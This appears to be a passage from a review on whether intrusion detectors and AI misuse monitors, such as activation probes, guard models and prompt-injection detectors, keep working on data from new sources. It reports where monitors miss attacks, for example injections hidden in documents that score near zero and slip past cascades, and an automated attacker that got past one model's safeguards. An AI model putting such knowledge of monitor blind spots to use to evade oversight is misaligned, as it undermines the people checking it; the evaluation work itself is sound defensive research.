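Some papers describe a different experiment as generalization. In *From Detection to Response*, Islam and Saha (2026) trained separate neural networks on CIC-IDS2018 and UNSW-NB15, and didn't test any network on the dataset it wasn't trained on. The UNSW-NB15 networks also had an extra layer and a special procedure for coping with rare attacks. In a section called "Cross-Dataset Generalization", Islam and Saha compare an accuracy of 99.84% on CIC-IDS2018 with 95.30% on UNSW-NB15, and take the small difference as evidence of strong generalization.

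They did show that a similar training method works on two datasets. That is useful to a site with plenty of labelled attacks of its own, but it doesn't show whether a finished detector would work at a site that buys one. The labels would also have made a direct transfer hard to interpret. Islam and Saha counted several other kinds of attack in UNSW-NB15, including reconnaissance, as distributed denial of service so that both datasets would have the same three classes. A detector that had learned to recognise floods of traffic would not have learned to flag someone quietly looking for weaknesses.

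The two experiments differ in whether the detector's weights and threshold changed between the home test and the away test. If they did, the second score measures retraining.

### Do these tests compare networks or datasets?

All the datasets in these transfer experiments came from testbeds or other staged recordings, and many have known faults. A detector might fail on the second dataset because of a labelling error or a quirk of the recording software. If so, the experiments would overstate how poorly detectors transfer between real networks.

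There is good evidence that such faults matter. The software that produced the flow records for CIC-IDS2017 divided some connections wrongly, and some labels were wrong too. Other researchers later went back to the raw traffic and corrected both. On the original version, the best F1 in Campos's strict home tests was 59.6%. On the corrected version it was 94.9%. The network and the week of traffic were the same, so a change in the data processing moved the score by 35 points without any change of site. (Some of the improvement may have come from an easier test, because the corrected version that Campos used kept only attacks that had succeeded.)

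Faults can also produce misleadingly high scores. Layeghy and Portmann's tree classifier scored 85.5% on TON_IoT when trained on BoT-IoT, but 77.6% when trained on TON_IoT itself. The classifier trained on BoT-IoT used only a single threshold on the time-to-live value. The same research group made both datasets. If it set up its attack machines in similar ways, this shortcut would have worked on both, and the high score would be weak evidence that the classifier works on anyone else's network.

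The objection is therefore a reason to doubt the exact figures, and we shouldn't read a loss of 56 points as a forecast for a real company. But it doesn't show that the detectors work on new networks. Layeghy and Portmann's datasets shared a flow format, which removes one of the main artificial differences, and performance still fell sharply. Real sites also differ in their recording software, so a company that installs someone else's detector has to deal with those differences. They are easier to fix than differences in what people do on the network.

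Laboratory data may make transfer look harder or easier than it is. Using only a handful of attack machines probably creates cleaner shortcuts for a detector to learn than a real network would, so its performance drops more on another network. But simulated staff do far fewer strange things than real staff, so a laboratory's benign traffic is probably too easy to classify. If a detector fails even on another laboratory's simpler traffic, the result gives no reason to trust it on a hospital's network.

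The best test would be to train a detector on labelled traffic from one organisation and run it on labelled traffic from several others. Such tests are rare because companies don't like to share their traffic and labelling it takes experts. Intrusion datasets usually contain millions of flows, but Apruzzese and colleagues cite an estimate that a company can label only 80 samples of malicious software a day.

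### Where transfer has a better chance

Some detectors use features that depend very little on the network. *FANCI*, by Schüppen, Teubert and colleagues, describes a detector for computers infected with malware that finds its controller by generating long lists of internet domain names and trying them one by one. Most of the names don't exist, so the infected computer receives many error replies. The detector classifies each name using only features of the name itself.

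A made-up domain name doesn't change with the network's speed, the time of day or the settings of the flow software, which rules out most of the shortcuts in the flow datasets. Schüppen and colleagues could also evaluate the detector on real traffic, including recordings from a large university's campus network, with malicious names from 59 generating algorithms. Apruzzese and colleagues found that mixing attacks from one source with benign traffic from another is risky with flow records, but a domain name carries no trace of the network's bandwidth or the attacker's operating system.

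Benign failed lookups can still differ between networks. People mistype addresses in different languages, and badly configured programs look up non-existent names that may be specific to one company. If a company's own software produced random-looking names, the detector could raise false alarms there that it never raised at the university. To check for this before deployment, an operator could run the detector for a week on the company's failed lookups and read the names it flags.

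## Do AI misuse classifiers work on data from a new source?

An AI misuse monitor could rely on quirks of its training text, much as an intrusion detector can rely on port numbers or time-to-live values. For example, one collection of attacks may consist mostly of role-play and another of emails that begin with "Subject", so a classifier could learn to recognise the collection instead of the harm. Researchers can check for this by testing the classifier on text from a source not used in its training.

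### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Developers of misuse classifiers usually pool several public datasets, shuffle the prompts and keep some back for testing. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the pool into five parts and test on each part after training on the other four. Each test prompt therefore comes from a dataset that was also used for training, and it often has the same template and style as the training prompts.

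A leave-one-dataset-out test keeps back a whole dataset instead. With datasets $D_1, \dots, D_K$, the researcher trains a classifier $f_{-i}$ on every dataset except $D_i$, tests it on $D_i$, and repeats this for each $i$:

$$\text{score}_i = M(f_{-i},\, D_i)$$

Here $M$ is a measure such as accuracy. If a classifier does well in cross-validation and badly in this test, its good score depended on training with data from the same source. This test is easier in one way than most of the network experiments, which trained on a single dataset, because a classifier that learns from many sources has a better chance of finding what their attacks have in common.

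In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran this test on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless ones were mostly ordinary instructions and business emails. Fomin merged two similar password datasets, which left 17 rounds of testing. The classifiers were probes that read a language model's activations at the end of the user's message.

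| Monitored model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

An AUC of 0.996 means that the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a malicious one in 4 of every 1,000 pairs. At 0.912, it does so in 88. The official test splits didn't reveal this drop. The AUC on them was 0.997 because their prompts came from the same datasets as the training data. Using a much larger model didn't help much, since a probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC of 0.910 on left-out datasets.

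Six datasets had official test splits, so Fomin could compare accuracy on each of them with and without the dataset in training. These figures are for Llama-3.1-8B with a threshold of 0.5:

| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injected instructions) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
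| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (business emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset (mixed injections) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Mosscap and Enron each contain only one class, so they show which kind of error increased. The probe's miss rate on Mosscap rose from 0.5% to 20.6%, and its false-alarm rate on Enron rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. Its performance on SafeGuard hardly changed. The gap for deepset is also small, but its test split has only 116 prompts, so chance could easily account for it.

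The type of attack didn't predict how well a probe would do. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct requests for harmful material, yet the Llama probe caught 91% of the first and 43% of the second when each was left out of training. Results on one model also didn't predict results on another. The Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections in the output of an agent's tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of it.

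### What the probes had learned

Fomin trained another classifier to identify a prompt's source dataset from the activations. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so identifying one of them was enough to determine a prompt's label.

The 96.6% shows that a shortcut was available, but not that the probes used it. Fomin therefore looked at the features behind their decisions, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a long list of features of which only a few are active at once. Ideally each feature stands for one concept, such as role-play. If a feature has weight $w_j$ in the full classifier and $w_j^{(-i)}$ when dataset $i$ is left out, its retention is

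$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature whose weight falls from 10 to 2 when one dataset is removed has a retention of 0.2. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. These made up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama and 44% on Gemma. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the share on Llama from 14% to 56%.

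The rule also can't distinguish a shortcut from a real sign of harm that appears in only one dataset. After the merger, Mosscap was the only source of password-extraction attacks, and it accounted for more of the shortcuts than any other dataset. Some of those features may simply detect attempts to extract a password. A classifier trained without such attempts would give those features little weight even if they were valid signs of harm.

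When Fomin removed all 14 features, the AUC changed by only 0.1 point, because other features carried much the same information. Hakim and colleagues found something similar in network detectors, which relied on broad port categories once the exact ports were gone. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap.

Seven standard remedies did little to improve the overall score on left-out datasets. The largest gain was 0.7 points, from deleting shortcut features on Gemma. Penalising the classifier for revealing which dataset an example came from raised the score by 0.4 points, balancing the classes made almost no difference, and reweighting datasets or attack types lowered it by 0.5 to 1 point.

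Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered the score by 1.75 points, whereas deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. Deleting the dataset-identifying directions improved detection by 21 points on one set of malicious emails but reduced it by 34 on InjecAgent. These directions apparently also carry information about harm, so it is hard to remove information about the source without also removing information about harm.

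### Does the test exaggerate the gap?

When Fomin left out Enron, the remaining email datasets consisted wholly or mostly of attacks, so the training data linked emails with attacks. This probably explains part of the rise in false alarms on Enron. A company that moves a monitor to a new platform would rarely go from data with almost no harmless emails to data full of them. A leave-one-dataset-out test would be fairer if each dataset contained both attacks and harmless examples.

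In Fomin's data, the average gap in accuracy was still 12.5 points on five datasets with a better mix of malicious and harmless prompts, so single-class datasets cannot explain all of it. Some single-class datasets make the average gap smaller. For example, prompts from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, were easy to classify whether or not Dolly was in the training data.

Another problem with the main AUC figure is that Fomin calculated it after pooling scores from different classifiers, one for each left-out dataset. Suppose one classifier gives a harmless prompt 0.1 and a malicious one 0.4, while another, tested on a different dataset, gives a harmless prompt 0.6 and a malicious one 0.9. Each classifier ranks its own dataset perfectly. But after pooling, the malicious prompt at 0.4 ranks below the harmless one at 0.6, so one of the four malicious-harmless pairs is in the wrong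 order and the AUC is 0.75.

Cross-validation also pools scores from several classifiers, but they are trained on nearly identical data, so their scores should be on nearly the same scale. Some of the 8.4 points may therefore come from mismatched scales rather than a failure to recognise attacks. A mismatch can't explain all of them, because AUC ranged from 0.994 down to 0.655 within single left-out datasets, where no such mismatch arises. A mismatch would also cause problems on a platform that kept its old threshold. The threshold that gave the best F1 varied from 0.01 to 0.73 across Fomin's datasets.

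Leaving out a dataset can also remove a whole kind of attack, as it did with Mosscap. The test then measures both whether the probe works on a new source and whether it recognises a new kind of misuse, which is harder. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, detection of direct harmful requests fell from about 70% to 45%.

Two flaws probably make the gap look smaller instead. About a tenth of the prompts, all harmless, were exact copies of prompts in another dataset, so the probe had already seen some of the text that was meant to be new. Fomin expects the gap to widen without the copies. Choosing the layer by its score on the left-out datasets also slightly favoured the probe for three of the four models.

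*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) trains jailbreak detectors on four sources and tests them on five others, but 97% of the prompts in this part of the evaluation are jailbreaks. That leaves few harmless prompts for measuring false alarms.

### Probes against ready-made guard models

A platform that doubts its own probe could install a ready-made guard instead. Fomin compared the Llama probe, still tested only on left-out datasets, with Meta's PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3, and with Llama-3.1-8B working from written instructions. In each comparison the probe's threshold gave the same false-alarm rate as the guard:

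| Attacks caught (guard / probe) | PromptGuard 2, at 0.4% false alarms | Llama Guard 3, at 3.0% | Llama with instructions, at 4.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 37% / 46% | 97% / 64% | 86% / 67% |
| Jailbreaks | 49% / 20% | 29% / 56% | 60% / 63% |
| Injections in outside text | 37% / 21% | 27% / 60% | 7% / 65% |
| Password extraction | 100% / 12% | 15% / 54% | 32% / 63% |

At a 3% false-alarm rate, the probe did better than Llama Guard on everything except harmful requests, which Llama Guard is designed to catch. But 3% is high for a large platform. At 0.4%, which is closer to what such a platform could use, the probe did worse than PromptGuard 2 on three of the four kinds of attack. It caught 21% of injections in outside text, and PromptGuard 2 caught 37%. This conflicts with Fomin's summary, according to which probes beat all three guards on these injections.

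The comparison may be unequal. Fomin kept each test dataset out of the probe's training data but couldn't control Meta's training data, which may have included some of these prompts or similar ones. The results of a guard that works from instructions also depend on how those instructions are worded. Across four wordings, Llama's detection of injections in outside text ranged from 11% to 93%, and the wording that caught 93% also flagged 19% of harmless prompts.

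### New subjects and new formats

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, looked more closely at harmless text, where a misuse monitor makes most of its mistakes if misuse is rare. They trained three prompt-injection detectors on the same data. One was a simple statistical model that counts words and pairs of words. The others were DistilBERT and DeBERTa, two small language models that they fine-tuned for the task. The figures for those two are averages over five training runs:

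| | Word counts | DistilBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on familiar data | 0.966 | 0.983 | 0.988 |
| False alarms on familiar data | 5.1% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| False alarms on outside security-related prompts | 46% | 46% | 31% |
| F1 on new subject areas | 0.951 | 0.889 | 0.960 |
| False alarms on harmless prompts in new formats | 79% | 78% | 81% |

The outside prompts in the third row were harmless questions and instructions that touched on security, system prompts or the behaviour of AI models. Shire and Kim chose them by topic from three public collections, without looking at what any detector flagged. DeBERTa, which had the best F1 on familiar data, flagged nearly a third of these outside prompts. No threshold brought any of the three detectors below 10% false alarms on them while keeping an F1 of at least 0.95 on familiar data. DeBERTa gave scores above 0.9, far from borderline,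 to about a third of all the harmless security prompts, including some that Shire and Kim wrote themselves.

How often DeBERTa flagged prompts depended on their source as well as their topic. It flagged 37% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations absent from its training data, but only 18% and 5% of those from two collections that had contributed reworded prompts to that data. Some of this difference arose because the LMSYS prompts contained instruction-like phrases more often, but part of it remained after Shire and Kim allowed for that.

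They then tried to fix this by adding 419 harmless security-related examples to the training data. DeBERTa's false-alarm rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on the prompts Shire and Kim had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the outside prompts. Testing only on prompts like the added examples would have made the problem look solved.

DistilBERT made opposite errors in two new subject areas. On computer code, it caught only 44% of attacks but raised few false alarms. On legal text, it caught 99% of attacks but flagged about a quarter of harmless passages, a rate that varied widely between training runs. The average score across four subject areas hides both problems. The monitor would miss attacks on a coding platform, and its false alarms would interrupt lawyers at a law firm.

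Shire and Kim measured the false-alarm rates of around 80% on harmless prompts from their difficult security set. They changed the format of these prompts by, for instance, storing them as data records or surrounding them with other text. DeBERTa already flagged 38% of the set in its original format, so the new formats roughly doubled the rate. These results don't show that 80% of a platform's ordinary traffic would set off alarms.

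### Thresholds that work in one place

Even a detector that separates attacks from harmless text on a new source can fail if its threshold is in the wrong place. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested this with three released detectors, one from ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's PromptGuard 2. For each detector, Biswas chose the threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset, then used it unchanged on four other datasets.

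The three detectors missed between 1% and 14% of jailbreaks, which resemble the attacks they were trained to catch. They missed between 69% and 97% of injections inside documents that changed the AI's task without adding harmful content. ProtectAI's false-alarm rate also rose from 1% to 40% on harmless emails and tables. A new threshold could not have solved this, because the detectors' AUC on those injections was between 0.42 and 0.63, near the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

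The missed attacks also scored very close to zero. This is partly because any missed attack scores below the threshold, and the thresholds were only 0.004 to 0.028. But the missed attacks averaged even lower, about 0.001 to 0.007. In a cascade, such attacks would probably never reach the second check.

A common measure of calibration did not reveal the problem. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the texts it scores at 0.1 are attacks. On a set of 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, one PromptGuard 2 model had a calibration error of only 0.062, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907. The overall error was barely lower than the 0.072 (60/838) that a useless detector would get by giving every text a score of zero.

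Biswas also trained an early detector on one collection of direct prompts, and it flagged almost every document from other sources, harmless or not. It had learned to recognise text from outside its training domain rather than injections.

The closest thing to a platform test uses real chatbot traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five jailbreak detectors on each of four open models. Four of the detectors use the model's internal signals, and the fifth uses how unlikely the text is. They set thresholds to flag 5% of the tidy, purpose-written instructions in Dolly, then applied them to two collections of real users' prompts, ToxicChat and WildChat. On ToxicChat, one detector flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts, depending on the model. On WildChat, the false-alarm rate was above 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

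Some of the excess could be due to chance, because Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold from only 200 prompts. But they calculated that chance should rarely push the rate above about 9%, and most of the combinations exceeded that. Two detectors also had an advantage on Dolly because their reference data included Dolly prompts, but others without it had the same trouble.

Setting the threshold on real users' prompts instead brought false alarms close to 5%, but a simple probe on Llama-2 then caught 71% of attacks, down from 95% with the old threshold. On this traffic, the probe could catch 95% only with more false alarms than intended. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 42% of attacks on any model, even though their AUC was as high as 0.96.

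Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either. The real users' messages in ToxicChat and WildChat seem to resemble each other more than they resemble Dolly's purpose-written instructions. If so, part of the performance drop in laboratory tests comes from unrealistic harmless text, and a monitor may degrade less when it moves from one busy chatbot to another.

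### Classifiers moved between social networks

Researchers have studied the same problem for longer in hate-speech detection, where a company may train a classifier on one social network's posts and use it on another's. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) cites work from 2018 to 2023 to support the view that classifiers learn shortcuts specific to one dataset and do poorly on others. Shahi and Majchrzak (2025), in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, noted that many studies still use data from a single platform, which does not guarantee that a model will work elsewhere.

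Newer classifiers of the same type still have this weakness. *HateBench* (2025) found that a model trained only on Wikipedia comments did markedly worse on other datasets. In *To Jev or Not?* (2026), DistilBERT had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and other posts) of 0.80 to 0.82 on the dataset it was trained on. When trained on one dataset, it scored only 0.43 on a second and 0.27 on HateCheck, a set of functional tests. When trained on another dataset, it scored 0.46 and 0.33 on the same two. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if half the posts were hateful.

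Large language models did better, even though they had not been trained on these datasets. In the same comparison, commercial models had the highest scores on three of four datasets. But their performance still varies between platforms. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) tested several models on memes and posts from 4chan, X and Weibo. Gemini 3 raised few false alarms but missed many hateful posts on X and Weibo. The platforms differ in language, culture and format, and the result doesn't show which of these caused the misses.

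Hate speech is a harder case than biological weapons in one respect, because definitions of what counts as hateful vary more between datasets. Part of each drop in performance on a new dataset therefore comes from the change in definition.

### Does pretraining make the drop smaller?

A network detector usually learns only from its training flows. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of text that a polite request and a rude one can mean the same thing. This should help it recognise harmful requests written in an unfamiliar style.

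Several results suggest that what a classifier learns can carry over to new data. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) trained a language model on a collection of hate-speech datasets, leaving out one at a time. The trained model generally did better on the omitted dataset than a model given only instructions. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) found that a simple classifier using a large model's text representations transferred better to new datasets than a smaller, fully fine-tuned model. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained a model to spot requests for cyberattacks. Its improvement at spotting dangerous actions by AI agents was 75% as large as that of a model trained directly on that task.

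Pretraining alone is not enough, however. Fomin's probes used the activations of pretrained models and still lost 8 to 16.5 points. Shire and Kim's table allows a more direct comparison, because all three detectors learned from the same examples and the word-count model had no pretraining. DeBERTa did better than the word-count model on the outside security prompts. DistilBERT did no better than word counts on those prompts and did worse on new subject areas. All three failed about equally on new formats. A pretrained model has the information to recognise harm, but training on a narrow set of examples can still lead it to rely on vocabulary and format.

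Layeghy and Portmann's supervised network detectors lost 56 points of F1 on average, while Fomin's Llama probe lost 8.4 points of AUC. These drops can't be compared directly because F1 and AUC measure different things. If a detector ranks every attack above every harmless item at a new site, but all the scores fall below the old threshold, its AUC is 1 and its F1 is 0. Unlike AUC, F1 also depends on the base rate.

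The training data differed too. Layeghy and Portmann's detectors learned from one dataset at a time, and Fomin's probes from 16. In the hate-speech test where DistilBERT was also trained on one dataset at a time, it lost about 35 to 55 points of macro-F1, which is much closer to the network detectors' drop. This suggests that having many training sources may explain as much of the probes' smaller drop as pretraining does. It doesn't prove that text classifiers are as fragile as network detectors, because HateCheck is deliberately difficult and macro-F1 is a slightly different measure.

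### The test that nobody has published

No published study appears to have trained a misuse monitor on one AI provider's logs and tested it on another's. All the tests above use public datasets instead of providers' logs. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) evaluated a range of commercial and open monitors, but had no access to the monitors that companies such as Anthropic use internally. It also found no general public evaluation of those internal monitors.

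Public collections of conversations are imperfect substitutes for data from an ordinary assistant. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where people try out and compare models. It therefore contains a lot of probing, sexual content and jailbreaks, and its rates of misuse may differ from an ordinary assistant's. It probably also contains few conversations in which people paste in company contracts or have an agent work for hours on a large codebase.

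A monitor moved from one provider to another could do better or worse than these tests suggest. Two general-purpose assistants probably receive similar homework questions and requests for code, so their traffic should be more alike than Enron's emails and a collection of password-extraction attempts. But each provider has its own rules, tools and message formats, and a monitor trained on one provider's logs would learn from that provider's past decisions about what to flag. Kramár and colleagues' test between Google products comes closest to such a move, though Google ran both products and could read the traffic on each.

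## What a sound test of a detector requires

Nearly all the transfer tests so far used public datasets, and a detector can score well on a public dataset for reasons that don't hold on a working network or AI platform. Sommer and Paxson thought designing a sound test was harder than building the detector. They wanted researchers to test on real traffic, ideally from several sites, and to get the labels independently of the detector. Researchers should also examine the detector's errors by hand, along with a sample of its correct results to check whether it was right for a good reason. Finally, the people who run a network should use the detector in their daily work and judge whether it helps.

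### What was wrong with the DARPA data

For years, the standard public data for testing intrusion detectors came from a simulation. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran two large evaluations for DARPA, in 1998 and 1999. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes how the organisers imitated the traffic of a government site with hundreds of users and launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types against the test bed. The KDD Cup, a machine-learning competition, drew its 1999 dataset from the DARPA recordings. According to KDnuggets (2007), a data-mining news site, researchers kept using both datasets after serious criticism because they had nothing better.

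McHugh made much of the criticism in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*. He found no published evidence that the simulated benign traffic would set off false alarms as often as real traffic does. This gap was serious because the evaluation ranked detectors partly by their false alarms. Real networks carry a lot of harmless rubbish, such as malformed packets and storms of packets from badly written software, and the organisers had apparently not included it. The mix of attacks was also unrealistic. The 1998 data had 64 probes (attempts to find out what a network contains) and 114 attempts by ordinary users to seize an administrator's powers, though probes were by far the most common attack in practice.

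Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, showed how much these faults could matter. They built a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It checked one byte of each packet that opened a connection and raised an alarm if that byte had a value that had not appeared in the training data. The best version used the third of the four numbers in the sender's address. It detected 79 of 177 attacks, or 45%, with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the official 1999 evaluation detected 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to find.

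Mahoney and Chan then mixed in real traffic from a university server, and the same detector caught no attacks. In the simulation's attack-free weeks, only 29 outside addresses had opened a connection, so an unfamiliar address almost always meant an attack. The real server received connections from 24,924 outside addresses, and new ones kept appearing.

The time-to-live value was another shortcut. According to KDnuggets, every malicious packet in the DARPA data had a value of 126 or 253, while almost all benign ones had 127 or 254. Mahoney and Chan attribute the difference of one to the organisers generating attacks and background traffic on different machines. The scores alone gave no reason to suspect any of this. Mahoney and Chan discovered it because they examined their own detectors' correct detections and could not explain them. Some of these detectors had caught attacks on public web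 servers because they came from unfamiliar addresses, though such servers get visitors from unfamiliar addresses all the time.

### Why real conversations are scarce

Lincoln Laboratory simulated its traffic largely to protect privacy. A packet's payload can contain private emails and passwords, so public collections of real traffic leave it out. These collections can still be used to test a detector that needs only flow records, but not one that reads the payload.

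Chatbot conversations have no equivalent of a flow record. A misuse monitor has to read the text, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, employers and marriages. Removing names helps only a little, because somebody's job and town may be enough to identify them. Developers outside the large AI companies therefore rely on donated or synthetic conversations.

In November 2026 the AI developer Reflection AI published a monitor built on an unusually large mixture of the two. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe an activation probe that looks for misuse in cybersecurity. They trained it on 52,387 sessions with AI agents. About half the sessions were what they call deployment data, a third came from an automated attacker that tried to talk agents into harmful work, and the rest came from two outside suppliers,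 Gray Swan and Handshake. They tested it on separate sessions from the same sources, with one set of thresholds throughout:

| Source of test sessions | Harmful sessions flagged | Benign sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker (synthetic) | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Handshake | 98.1% | 9.6% |

A company that tested this probe only on synthetic sessions would expect 2.5% false alarms and get almost three times as many on the deployment data. (The Gray Swan figure is imprecise, with a standard error of nearly nine points.)

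The synthetic data lacked variety. Alfano and colleagues compared probes trained on similar numbers of examples, using a version of AUC that counts only false-alarm rates up to 10%, where 0.5 is chance. On the deployment and supplier data, a probe trained only on synthetic sessions scored 0.698, while one trained on a mixture of all the sources scored 0.836. The fake tools in many of the synthetic sessions do not seem to be the problem. A language model often made up the output of the commands that an agent ran, yet a probe trained on such sessions did almost as well on sessions with real commands as one trained on real commands.

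By the 2010 standard, this test is better than most because it covers several sources and gives separate results for each. But every source in the table also contributed training data, so the table doesn't show how well the probe would work on a new source.

### Labels from another language model

The labels in Reflection AI's data came from a language model rather than a person. A language model first divided each session into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation. A language-model judge then assessed each chunk using a fixed set of questions about Reflection AI's cybersecurity policy. When an answer was uncertain, the judge moved to more specific questions or followed both possible answers. A chunk got a label only if every path led to the same verdict. The training data alone contains 1,041,072 labelled chunks.

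In the main result, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test data, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model prompted to monitor text, detected 72.7%. Both used thresholds chosen to flag at most 5% of benign sessions in a separate validation set. But the same judge, using the same policy, had labelled the training, validation and test data. The 93.1% is therefore the share of chunks the judge labelled harmful that the probe also flagged. Kimi K3 was given the same policy, but only the probe was trained on the judge's labels, about a million of them.

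Suppose the judge consistently overlooks one kind of misuse, such as destroying a company's records under the pretext of routine maintenance. The probe learns from the judge that such requests are harmless and lets them pass, and the test then counts each of them as a correct result. In this invented example there are 1,000 harmful chunks, and the judge mislabels 100 of them as harmless:

| | Caught, of 900 labelled harmful | Caught, of 100 mislabelled | Measured detection rate | True detection rate |
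|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 837 | 0 | 93% | 84% |
| Text monitor | 657 | 73 | 73% | 73% |

The probe's real lead is 11 points, but the test reports 20. The text monitor also does worse than the table suggests, because the test counts its 73 correct alarms as false. To stay within the permitted false-alarm rate, the tester would have to raise the monitor's threshold, which would lower its measured detection rate further.

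In general, if the judge misses a share $m$ of all harmful chunks, and the probe catches a share $R$ of those labelled harmful and $R_m$ of those the judge missed, the true detection rate is

$$(1-m)R + mR_m$$

If the probe catches the cases the judge overlooked as often as the others, the measured rate is right ($R_m = R$). Only mistakes that the judge and the probe share distort it.

Alfano and colleagues found evidence that the probe does not share all of the judge's mistakes. They read chunks that the probe had flagged but the judge had labelled harmless, in sessions that contained harm elsewhere, and many appeared to be harmful. The probe's true false-alarm rate on chunks may therefore be lower than measured. But this kind of inspection can't find harmful chunks that both the judge and the probe missed. To find those, someone would have to read chunks that both had passed. A random sample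 would contain few mistakes, so it would be quicker to start with chunks that several unrelated text monitors had flagged.

Having a judge check its own work is not enough either, because it can reach the same wrong answer each time. Reflection AI's judge left fewer than 0.1% of the requests and agent actions in the test data unlabelled, though Alfano and colleagues describe the boundary between defensive and offensive work as "often highly nuanced". The misuse-monitoring benchmark that Pramod and colleagues built at Oxford gives an idea of how much self-agreement can mislead. They had Claude Opus 5 mark the message in each session where the agent first commits to something harmful. A second instance of the same model marked 40 of the sessions again and chose exactly the same message in 37. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, did so in only 27. Anyone who had run only the first comparison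 would have thought the labels much more certain than they are, though neither comparison shows which model was right.

Two further tests of Reflection AI's probe used labels that did not come from its judge. One used CyberSecEval, Meta's collection of both requests for help with known attack techniques and harmless security questions. With the thresholds unchanged, the probe caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. The probe's large lead had disappeared, but this doesn't prove that the lead came from mistakes the probe shared with its judge. CyberSecEval consists of single requests and the probe had learned mostly from long sessions, so that difference could also explain the result.

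The probe did better on the other test. It reads the activations of Beam, the Reflection AI model. Gray Swan's automated attacker had already got past Beam's safeguards in 1,282 of 15,507 attempts, according to Gray Swan's own judge. When Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks, the probe flagged 1,195 of them, or 93%, by the end of the agent's response. That seems unlikely if the probe's detection rate came mainly from copying one judge's quirks, though Gray Swan had also supplied some of the training data.

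### What a 5% false-alarm rate means

McHugh argued that a detector's false alarms should be divided by the number of times it had to decide whether to raise an alarm. He criticised the DARPA evaluators for reporting false alarms per day, because that figure depends on how busy the network is. On four days he sampled from the 1998 data, the simulated site's traffic averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, while traffic in one university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500. A detector with five false alarms a day at the simulated site could have had 50 or more in that building without being wrong in a larger share of its decisions.

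The Reflection AI result changes considerably when counted by session instead of by chunk. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%, but a harmful session contains about nine such chunks on average, and a monitor has to catch only one to flag the session. Counted by session, the probe caught 94.1% and Kimi K3 92.6%. The probe's advantage is therefore in finding each harmful step, which matters to a company that wants to interrupt an agent mid-task but adds very little for one that only wants to know which sessions to review.

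The 5% is a share of benign sessions, while the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's cascade flagged in its silent trial is a share of exchanges. The hundredfold gap therefore overstates how much stricter Anthropic's result was. With 20 exchanges to a session and independent errors, Anthropic's rate would flag about 1% of sessions. Reflection AI's benign sessions were also deliberately difficult, whereas Anthropic used ordinary traffic and was looking for a different kind of misuse.

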